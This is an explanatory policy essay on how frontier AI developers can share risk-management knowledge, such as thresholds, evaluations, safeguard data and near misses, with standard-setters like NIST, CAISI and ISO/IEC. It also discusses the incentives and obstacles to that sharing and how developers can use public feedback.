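# How frontier AI developers can share risk-management knowledge with standards bodies and use public feedback

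## Developers, standard-setters and the promises made so far

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Before and after they release a model, they run evaluations, which test what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Some evaluations concern severe harms, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers learn things from this work that outsiders mostly cannot, because outsiders lack the unreleased models, the test results and the staff who know which tests failed and why.

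Other organisations write the documents that define good practice for everyone. Some are standards bodies, which develop specifications by consensus among many interested parties. Others are government agencies, above all the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department that issues guidelines and early drafts of standards. These standard-setters need much of what developers know. Without that knowledge, a committee writing a testing standard may well prescribe tests that developers tried and dropped a year earlier.

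Information flows, or should flow, from developers to standard-setters. It can pass through government testing agreements, sharing between companies, incident reports and the drafting of standards. Information also flows from the public to developers, through written comments, surveys and organised deliberation. The public here means everyone outside the company with a stake in the result, including academics, civil-society groups, businesses that depend on the models, and people who have never used one but would also be harmed if something went badly wrong.

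Developers have reason to seek public feedback on how much risk is acceptable. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but that measurement doesn't determine how much help is too much. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges in its report on risk thresholds that settling the acceptable trade-off between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input".

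### What a safety framework contains

Both flows bear on the same document, the safety framework. This is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first companies adopted it later that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks and finds nine recurring parts:

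- capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards
- security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run a copy)
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities
- a timetable for those evaluations
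- internal and external accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

All twelve frameworks had deployment safeguards, accountability provisions and an update procedure, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development. Nvidia and Cohere concentrated on risks in particular domains rather than only on catastrophic risks, while xAI and Magic relied on quantitative benchmark scores far more than the others did.

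Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and OpenAI counts only help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. At this threshold, OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls in place during development. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

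Nearly every important word in that rule needs interpretation. Anyone applying it has to decide what counts as meaningful help and how to show that a safeguard minimises a risk sufficiently. OpenAI's staff have working answers because they have to apply the rule to real models, and a standard-setter would want this sort of knowledge.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the general pattern as an "if-then" structure with two thresholds in sequence. An enabling capability threshold marks the abilities that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The second test, applied after the safeguards are in place, is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers disagree about the baseline for that test. They can hold the risk to a fixed historical level, which is clear and consistent but may handicap a careful company if its rivals are careless.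 Or they can count only the risk that their model adds to what is already available, but then the accepted level may rise with each release, which the Forum calls "risk creep". The Forum leaves the choice of baseline open, and more evaluations will not settle it because it is partly a question about who should bear which risks.

### Guidelines, standards and laws

NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide presentation from March 2026, uses "standard" more narrowly than people who apply the word to any document that describes good practice. The difference matters to a developer deciding whom to talk to.

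A guideline is advice that one organisation issues in its own name. NIST may consult hundreds of people about a guideline, but it can publish one without anyone's agreement, and no company has to follow it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government centre that tests frontier models, also works on guidelines. Under its earlier name, it published a second public draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Some of NIST's technical publications give narrower advice. According to NIST's summary, NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse the results of tests on language models.

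Consensus standards come from a different process. NIST uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the bodies that write standards but does not write them itself. One of those bodies, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), has an AI committee that prepares the American position for international work. That work takes place mainly in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has dozens of AI standards published or in progress. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems.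 In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing the standards meant to support the European Union's AI Act.

NIST cannot issue a consensus standard. It describes government agencies in the American system as "one set of stakeholders among many". The agency does research before standardisation begins, sends experts to the committees and helps users apply the results. Its staff contribute to SC 42 projects on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it), and it supplies the editor for a planned data format for reporting AI incidents. It also prepares "zero drafts", early texts written with public input for a standards body to take over. A developer that briefs NIST is therefore informing one influential participant in the committee rather than the whole committee.

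Law is the third kind of document. Legislatures pass statutes, authorized agencies write regulations under them, and companies that disobey can face penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 is the closest American example. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other subjects, how they define and assess their capability thresholds.

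| Document | Who issues it | How the text is settled | Must a developer follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NIST, CAISI | The agency decides, often after public comment | No |
| Consensus standard | INCITS under ANSI; ISO/IEC; CEN-CENELEC | Participants reach consensus under the body's rules | Only if a law or contract refers to it |
| Statute or regulation | Legislatures, and agencies that they empower | A vote, or a formal rulemaking | Yes, where it applies |

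The exception in the middle row matters because a committee's drafting can acquire legal weight some years after the committee has finished. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows a European standard that the European Commission has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer must describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is harder to classify, because companies choose whether to sign it but it exists to help them show compliance with the AI Act. METR records that signatories commit to defining measurable tiers of risk for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

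The best-known American guideline in this field is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023. It is for any organisation that designs, deploys or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the setting and find the risks), measure (analyse and track them) and manage (rank them and act). NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so the AI RMF has no counterpart to OpenAI's High threshold, and two developers could both follow it in good faith while accepting very different levels of risk. The framework has still been influential. NIST notes that standards cite it, and the agency has published tables that match its contents to those of other frameworks. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency retitled and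 last revised on 30 September 2026, still lists it.

### The centre that tests frontier models, 2023 to 2026

CAISI is the federal office a developer is most likely to deal with, and it has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*) as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it within NIST. In its first phase, the institute drafted guidelines and worked with its British counterpart to test a model before release.

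On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other tasks included assessing foreign AI systems for back doors, working with other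 parts of NIST on guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

By 12 October 2026 news reports were calling the centre by its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change very probably resulted from an order that President Trump signed on 29 September, described in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in non-statutory material. The new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI. The centre's work hardly changed. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the June 2025 list almost word for word,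 with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI probably remained within NIST in late 2026. Lutnick's 2025 statement explicitly placed the centre there. The centre's 2026 page has no such statement, and the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), calls it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". But NIST hosts the page, and when the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. According to the Associated Press, the head of the "parent institute" was still doing both jobs in November.

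It was less clear whom CAISSI answered to in practice. In October, CNA carried a Reuters report, based on an article in The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which could affect the centre's independence as a testing partner.

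### What the companies promised

Developers have made public promises about both flows of information. The earliest important one dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of commitments at the White House. In the commitment on information sharing, they promised to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to create or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier safety, such as the NIST AI RMF, and to engage with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate". Four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum within the week.

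This commits the companies to contribute to standards, but only loosely. "Work toward" sets no deadline, and the companies did not specify what they would share or how often. A developer-only forum could satisfy much of the wording. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023, a limit that was significant then but matters very little now.

Sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati firms, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have since joined. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below those thresholds. The first six commitments cover this internal work, and the last two concern outsiders.

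Under Commitment VII, a company is publicly transparent about how it carries out the first six commitments, but it may withhold information that would "increase risk" or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". Signatories should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) illustrates how these two levels of disclosure might work. A company could state publicly that it believes its data-centre security meets its commitments, and give its home government details of the physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures. Belfield also stresses that commercial sensitivity alone does not justify silence. The company has to weigh it against the public benefit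 of disclosure, although it makes that judgement itself.

For standard-setters, the weakness of Commitment VII is its list of recipients. The commitment does not mention standards bodies, so a developer could honour it in full without sending anything to the people drafting a standard. A government testing centre such as CAISSI fits the description of a trusted actor fairly well, but INCITS or an ISO/IEC subcommittee fits it much less well because its members may include a developer's competitors and foreign experts.

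Commitment VIII is the one that concerns the public. Signatories agreed to explain how, if at all, outside actors such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of the company's models, judging whether its safety framework is adequate, and checking whether it follows that framework. A member of the public could therefore, in principle, have a say on the adequacy of the framework itself. But the words "if at all" greatly weaken the commitment, because a company that consults nobody can keep it by saying so.

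All of these promises are voluntary. The signatories to the 2023 and 2024 texts accepted no penalty for breaking them and gave no outside body the power to enforce them. Laws have since come to require some of what they promised, such as California's requirement to publish a framework. The 2023 companies had said that their commitments would last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The latest American agreement is also voluntary. In September 2026 technology executives agreed with Trump to establish voluntary standards and to work with "independent auditors" on whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies do under the agreement.

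## Why developers should share what they learn, and why they hold back

There is no penalty for breaking the promises of 2023 and 2024, so what a developer shares depends largely on what it expects to gain or lose. Researchers outside the companies were early to make the case for sharing. In December 2023 NIST asked the public how it should carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which had told the agency to write guidelines on evaluating and red-teaming powerful models. The replies are dated, since only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks at the time and President Trump has since rescinded the order, but they contain most of the arguments still in use.

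The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford, proposed the simplest rule. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) asked NIST to encourage developers to share best practices and the results of evaluations and red-teaming "unless this would be harmful". Under this rule, developers share by default and need a reason to withhold information.

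### The case for sharing

Developers have evidence that nobody else can get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, another reply to NIST, said there was no standard, scientifically grounded way to measure the potential for an AI catastrophe. The Federation thought the developers of the most capable models had to start the work, with NIST and standards bodies then helping to build a proper science of measuring this risk.

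This is true of only some evidence, because outsiders can learn a good deal from a model once they have access to it. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, by Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a role play in which the research organisation RAND had 14 teams of three people plan a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, others only the internet, and eight experts in security and biology then assessed the plans. Outsiders can run an experiment like this without a developer's internal records, but they do need a model, and the paper warns that the ordinary commercial interface may not give them enough technical information to test one accurately. The argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models and abandoned tests.

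The Frontier Model Forum's *Response to the Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House science office, notes that the US government has expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats that no one else has. A developer can measure whether its model explains a laboratory procedure correctly, but an official with access to intelligence may be better placed to judge whether that procedure is what stops real attackers. The Forum's members are developers, and they were asking for voluntary rather than compulsory testing, but the point holds regardless. It is a reason for developers and government to exchange knowledge, rather than for developers only to hand over test results.

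Standards written without developers' knowledge may also be wrong when they are published, or soon afterwards. In 2024 this was a forecast, since few standards for testing frontier models existed. Ee and colleagues expected rigid evaluation methods to become obsolete quickly, so they recommended that guidelines specify the outcome to test for, such as whether a model helps someone develop or obtain a CBRN weapon, and leave the method open.

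That advice complicates the argument for sharing, because drafters need to know less about developers' methods if a standard does not prescribe any. They still need to know which outcomes matter and what an evaluation score means outside the lab, and Schuett and colleagues observed that the link between evaluation results and real-world risk was unclear. A developer that tested a model before release and then monitored its use has some evidence about that link. It would have to keep sharing this evidence, because a single briefing goes out of date as fast as a test does.

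A safety lesson is usually more useful when every developer has it. If one company learns to block a trick that gets round its safeguards, an attacker can try the same trick on another company's model, so the public stays exposed until every company has the fix. Ee and colleagues add that sharing would reduce duplicated work. Companies were each doing their own threat modelling, which means tracing step by step how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, at a time when very few people could do it well.

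A developer's safeguards can also depend on those of its rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the version of Anthropic's framework it examined allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the company would then be adding little to the total risk. A developer with such a clause has a selfish reason to help its rivals improve their safeguards, because doing so makes its own easier to keep.

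Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone will use it. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted, on every criterion, the best provision already published by any of the twelve developers they studied. The median score was 18%. Secrecy cannot explain this gap, because the better provisions are in public documents. They caution that published commitments may differ from practice and that what suits one company may not suit another. Even so, the figures suggest that sharing will help most with lessons that other developers want and cannot easily discover themselves, and will help little where the obstacle is the money or effort needed to act on them.

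The remaining argument is about comparison. If developers use different methods, outsiders cannot tell whose model is safer. The word "red-teaming" shows the problem well. Ee and colleagues listed some of the things that went by that name in 2023:

- Microsoft had 20 of its own experts explore GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot freely, then brought in more than 50 for weekly sprints.
- OpenAI paid 50 outside experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for between 10 and 40 hours each.
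- At the DEF CON hacker conference, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to attempt up to 21 tasks on several companies' models.
- RAND ran its attack-planning exercise.

If four developers reported that their models had passed red-teaming, but each meant a different item on this list, a regulator would learn almost nothing about which model to worry about. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also used different methods and definitions, and Ee and colleagues argued that standardising them would make each policy's strengths and weaknesses easier to assess.

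With uniform methods, everyone who relies on the same test misses whatever that test misses. The same submission recommends layers of protection that do not all fail for the same reason, and cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, where a single tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. It therefore suggests that a developer have several independent teams look for risks. This is compatible with the recommendation to use uniform methods if developers report a common set of results and also keep running their own tests.

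### The reasons for holding back

Trade secrets are the most familiar obstacle. American law protects a trade secret only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that carelessly discloses one to a committee full of competitors could lose both the legal protection and its competitive advantage. Even Ee and colleagues, who wanted outsiders to have deep access to models, accepted that access needs enough security to stop intellectual property and model weights from leaking. They proposed that developers use structured access tools, which let an outsider run tests on a model without getting a copy of it.

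Standards bodies, however, rarely need to know how a model was built. They need to know which tests distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, how often those tests give misleading results, and what else developers have tried. Developers can usually share this without helping competitors, but some of the most useful knowledge is commercially sensitive. For example, a technique that draws out a model's full ability during a test may also show a competitor how to get more from its own product. A developer can reasonably keep such a technique from rivals, but that is not a reason to withhold it from a government tester who is bound to confidentiality.

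Companies also worry about legal liability. If a developer writes down that a safeguard failed, a plaintiff may later use the document to show that the company knew. Detailed public promises add to the legal risk. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that it is not yet legally clear what counts as a violation. They respond that this exposure "reflects the accountability that Frameworks are intended to provide".

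This answer works well for promises but less well for candour, because a developer that tests thoroughly and reports its failures creates far more evidence against itself than one that hardly tests at all. If courts and regulators punish developers for reporting failures rather than for causing harm, they reward developers for knowing less about their own systems. Legal protection for information that a developer volunteers can reduce this problem, provided the developer remains liable for any harm it causes.

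Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including frontier developers. The legal risk is greatest when rivals exchange prices or product plans, or agree to limit what they sell. Sharing a description of a new attack on safeguards is nothing like this, but an agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone has installed a particular safeguard is much closer to it, even if the motive is good. Developers can avoid most of the legal risk if they exchange only technical safety information and then decide separately what to do about it. However, this leaves joint restraint legally doubtful, though it might sometimes be the most valuable form of cooperation. Doubt alone can be enough to stop an exchange, because company lawyers don't get blamed for accidents that sharing would have prevented.

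An information hazard is true information that may help someone cause harm. For example, questions that test whether a model can assist with a biological weapon also list what a weapon-maker needs to know. The Federation of American Scientists wanted developers to publish most evaluation results and methods for any model above the lowest level of risk, but conceded that malicious actors could exploit the full details. It approved of Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to publish results after release where possible and delay some when safety required it.

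Developers can address this hazard better by delaying disclosure and limiting its audience than by staying silent. But anyone can read a published standard, so it must still omit dangerous details, even if the people drafting it have seen them. This objection to sharing is also easy to abuse, since an outsider who has not seen a result cannot tell whether the developer withheld it because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

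The most mundane obstacle is a lack of staff time, and it may be the most common. The people who know why a test failed are usually busy with the next test. In 2024, Ee and colleagues described capacity among AI risk-management professionals as "severely limited" and argued that the shortage was a reason for common methods, which would spare companies from repeating each other's work. That argument is fair, but a developer that writes up a finding uses its own staff time now, while much of the time saved comes later and goes to other companies.

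### An invented example

A made-up example shows how this can prevent sharing that would benefit everyone. Suppose that three developers each have one safety finding. Writing up a finding, clearing it with lawyers and handing it to a joint technical staff costs a developer 4 units. The staff then check the finding and send out a corrected version, which is worth 3 units to each of the three developers, including the one that supplied it.

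A developer that shares alone gives up 4 and gains 3, a net loss of 1, while its two rivals gain 3 each without sharing anything. If all three share, each gives up 4 and gains 9, a net gain of 5. All three would prefer this to nobody sharing, which leaves each with 0. But a developer does even better if it holds back while the other two share, because it gains 6 and gives up nothing. Whatever the others do, holding back leaves a developer better off by 1. So if each developer follows its own interest, none will share, and each will miss out on a net gain of 5.

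The table shows one developer's results under this arrangement and under two changes to it. Each cell gives the result if the developer shares, followed by the result if it holds back.

| Arrangement | Neither rival shares | One rival shares | Both rivals share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing costs 4; everyone receives the findings | −1 or 0 | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Sharing costs 2; everyone receives the findings | 1 or 0 | 4 or 3 | 7 or 6 |
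| Sharing costs 4; only contributors receive the findings | −1 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 5 or 0 |

Suppose legal protection cuts the cost of sharing from 4 to 2. Each developer gets back 3 from its own contribution, so it is now better off by 1 if it shares, whatever the others do. All three therefore share, and each gains 7. A smaller cut, to 3.5, would not change any developer's decision, because the cost would still be more than 3.

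If the cost stays at 4 but only companies that contribute receive the findings, a developer that holds back gets nothing. Once at least one rival is sharing, a developer gains by joining, and once all three are sharing, none has a reason to leave. But if nobody is sharing, the first company to start still loses 1, so that situation is stable too. A contributors-only rule can therefore sustain sharing but can't start it. Two developers could start it here by agreeing to begin on the same day, since each would gain 2 and the third could then gain 5 by joining them.

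The rule has a serious drawback for anyone who writes standards. NIST and the standards committees do not train frontier models, so they have no such findings to contribute. A strict contributors-only club could solve the problem among developers and still leave standard-setters without new knowledge, unless the members admitted them on other terms. Findings also differ in value, and a company could gain entry with a trivial one. Finally, the calculation covers only the three companies. Any benefit to the public strengthens the case for legislators to make sharing less burdensome, but a developer does not count that benefit when deciding whether to share.

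### How much developers share

Two studies have tried to measure sharing from public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) looked for evidence of what all 16 signatories had done: the original seven companies, eight more that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The study turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used only what each company had itself disclosed up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53% overall.

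Four of the indicators concern information sharing, and the results are very uneven.

| Indicator | Companies that met it | What earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST established |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | For Amazon and Anthropic, for example, membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
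| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models |

The last column matters as much as the scores, because a company could earn three of the four points through membership alone, and a member that had never contributed a finding would score as well as one that contributed every week. Wang and colleagues were stricter about sharing with government, where they gave no credit for consortium membership because they found no evidence that companies passed non-public information to the government through it. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but they counted that as public reporting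 instead.

A zero is also hard to interpret, because the companies had promised to report publicly on their models but not to publish evidence that they were keeping their other commitments. Some may share information privately, and some may lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government or another company. The 12.5% therefore means that two of the 16 companies left public evidence of sharing with government, and the other 14 may have shared information without leaving any.

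These results barely measure contributions to standards. The closest indicator is whether a company works with standards bodies on ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Fifteen of the 16 companies met it, but at least one of them, Anthropic, got the point by default because it makes no audio or image models.

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in twelve developers' safety frameworks, but did not assess what the developers did in practice. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm commitment a higher score than a statement that the company "may" do something. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

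Criterion 4.6.3 covers sharing information with other developers and with government. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90%. Anthropic committed to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than the company's ASL-2 safety level provides, and to tell bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about potentially worrying CBRN capabilities. G42 promised to share threat intelligence with industry partners, give its home government more detailed information, and take part in forums that set industry standards. Amazon scored 75% for describing concrete arrangements for exchanging threat information. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it listed what it would share but described the recipients only vaguely, with terms such as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI scored 10%. Half of the twelve companies scored 25% or less.

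The results for G42 and Anthropic need some care. Staff at SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, produced the scores, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The wording of frameworks can change quickly. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August the text was "we may notify", and xAI's score on the relevant criterion fell.

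OpenAI met all four of the information-sharing indicators that Wang and colleagues used but got 10% from Stelling and colleagues. These results can both be right because OpenAI had an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, while its framework mentioned work with government and industry without specifying what the company would share. A standard-setter that depends on OpenAI's information is therefore relying on a practice the company could stop without breaking its framework. Companies can also fail to keep written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public summary of a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

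Neither method can detect confidential exchanges that leave no public trace, so a developer that briefs officials every week under a non-disclosure agreement may look the same as one that never contacts them. Even when a channel is public, outsiders cannot tell from documents whether the developer shared its failures as well as its successes, or whether the information arrived in time for anyone to use it. Developers could answer some of these questions without revealing secrets. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it. A developer could use this report to state how many findings it had sent to government agencies, other companies and standards bodies, and the recipients could confirm the numbers.

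## What to share, with whom and when

The number of findings a developer has shared means little unless readers know what kinds of findings they were. Risk-management knowledge includes both the definition of a dangerous capability and a working method for bypassing a safeguard. A developer can safely publish the definition in a blog post but should share the method with very few people. The table sorts risk-management knowledge into seven kinds.

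| Kind of knowledge | What a standard-setter could do with it | What harm disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Choose which outcomes to require tests for | Point attackers to the most promising route |
| Evaluation methods | Specify tests that others can repeat | Expose dangerous questions, or let developers train models to pass |
| Evaluation results | Learn what a given score means | Advertise a dangerous ability, or start a race to match it |
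| Capability thresholds and the reasons for them | Agree on common definitions | Very little |
| Measured performance of safeguards | Set a minimum level and a way to measure it | Show attackers the weakest safeguard |
| Failed approaches | Avoid prescribing a test that doesn't work | Save rivals some effort |
| Near misses | Require the check that would have caught the fault | Reveal a gap that is still open, or invite lawsuits |

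Thresholds are the easiest to share, and many developers already publish them, but a committee also needs the reasoning behind them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way for models to reach the threshold for automated research is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. A committee that wanted to adopt this definition would have to ask why the factor is five rather than two or twenty. It would also need to know where the burden of proof lies. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help a novice build a weapon, though it hadn't shown that the model could. A standard that used the same threshold but required proof of danger would trigger the safeguards much later.

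To remedy loosely worded thresholds, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that bodies such as ISO, IEC, NIST and CEN-CENELEC develop a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. Safety frameworks could then refer to the list instead of each using its own terms. Pistillo suggests that developers first reach a preliminary consensus through the Frontier Model Forum.

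Evaluation results are of little use to a standards committee unless developers also share the methods that produced them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks (fixed questions graded automatically) made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders could clearly interpret the published results of only these benchmarks, because developers gave too little information about their other evaluations.

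The missing details are often dull and harmless. Publishing a test's time limit and its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, looked at a task on designing RNA sequences that gave human participants two to three hours and the model two hours for using tools and one million tokens. From these figures, the reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do.

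Developers need to take more care when sharing measurements of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 report on the protections for Claude Opus 4 that it is "difficult to identify a quantitative or precise target" for how robust they should be. Standard-setters therefore have no agreed number to copy and would need developers' own data, such as how long skilled testers took to get past each safeguard, but attackers could use the same data to decide where to start.

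How widely to share a threat model depends largely on whether attackers already know the route. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and assesses how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attacker's work. The attackers in these cases already know the methods they used. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes and share them with policymakers, which is sensible because a published list could give someone the idea.

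Near misses are usually safe to publish once the developer has closed the gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. A standards body could then require developers to check every route to a model, including those that only contractors use.

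Readers also need to know how widely the developer searched for incidents. After Anthropic reported three security incidents in 2026, the office of US Rep. Casar wrote to the company to ask which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. Readers need this information to judge whether three is a low number.

### Five audiences and a rule

A developer can choose among five audiences. Publication reaches everyone, including attackers, and can't be undone. A standards committee is a smaller audience, but a developer should assume that anything it tells the committee will spread beyond it. Vetted experts are individuals, such as virologists, whom a developer or agency has checked and bound to confidentiality. A government testing centre can hold secrets from several companies and compare them. In a classified setting, officials and company staff with security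 clearances can compare a developer's findings with intelligence about real attackers.

A reasonable rule is to share each piece of information as widely as possible while keeping the remaining hazard acceptable, and to publish a summary of anything withheld. The summary should state what kind of material is missing, why, and who has seen it. Developers should apply the rule to each part of a finding separately, so that they don't withhold a whole report because one paragraph is dangerous.

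The rule is harder to apply to hazards other than misuse. Sharing information with fewer people generally lowers the risk of misuse, but commercial and legal risks depend on who those people are. A developer may prefer to tell officials if it is worried about competition, or a rival if it fears a fine.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that government AI safety institutes are the best recipients for sensitive findings. Institutes have technical staff, don't compete with developers and, in most countries, don't regulate them. The EU's AI Office does regulate them, so Pistillo and Stix suggest an internal firewall there, or legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith. Their argument assumes the institutes are neutral. This was easier to assume of the American institute in 2024, before its staff were reportedly asked to report informally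 to the White House.

They would also tighten security as a capability gets closer to causing serious harm. An institute could begin by marking information as controlled but unclassified, then move to formal classification. In the United States, classifying a document on national-security grounds also exempts it from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

Classifying information would keep it from most people who write standards. Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing "tearlines", passages that give the substance of a secret report without revealing its sources or methods. A committee could learn from a tearline that a common type of test overstates the danger, without seeing any of the test questions.

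### When to share

The risk assessments that companies promised at Seoul in 2024 include, as appropriate, assessments before and during training. Belfield lists eight things that a company could disclose before a large training run begins:

- the expected start and end dates
- the amount of computation it expects to use
- a description of the training data, including whether they contain biological sequences
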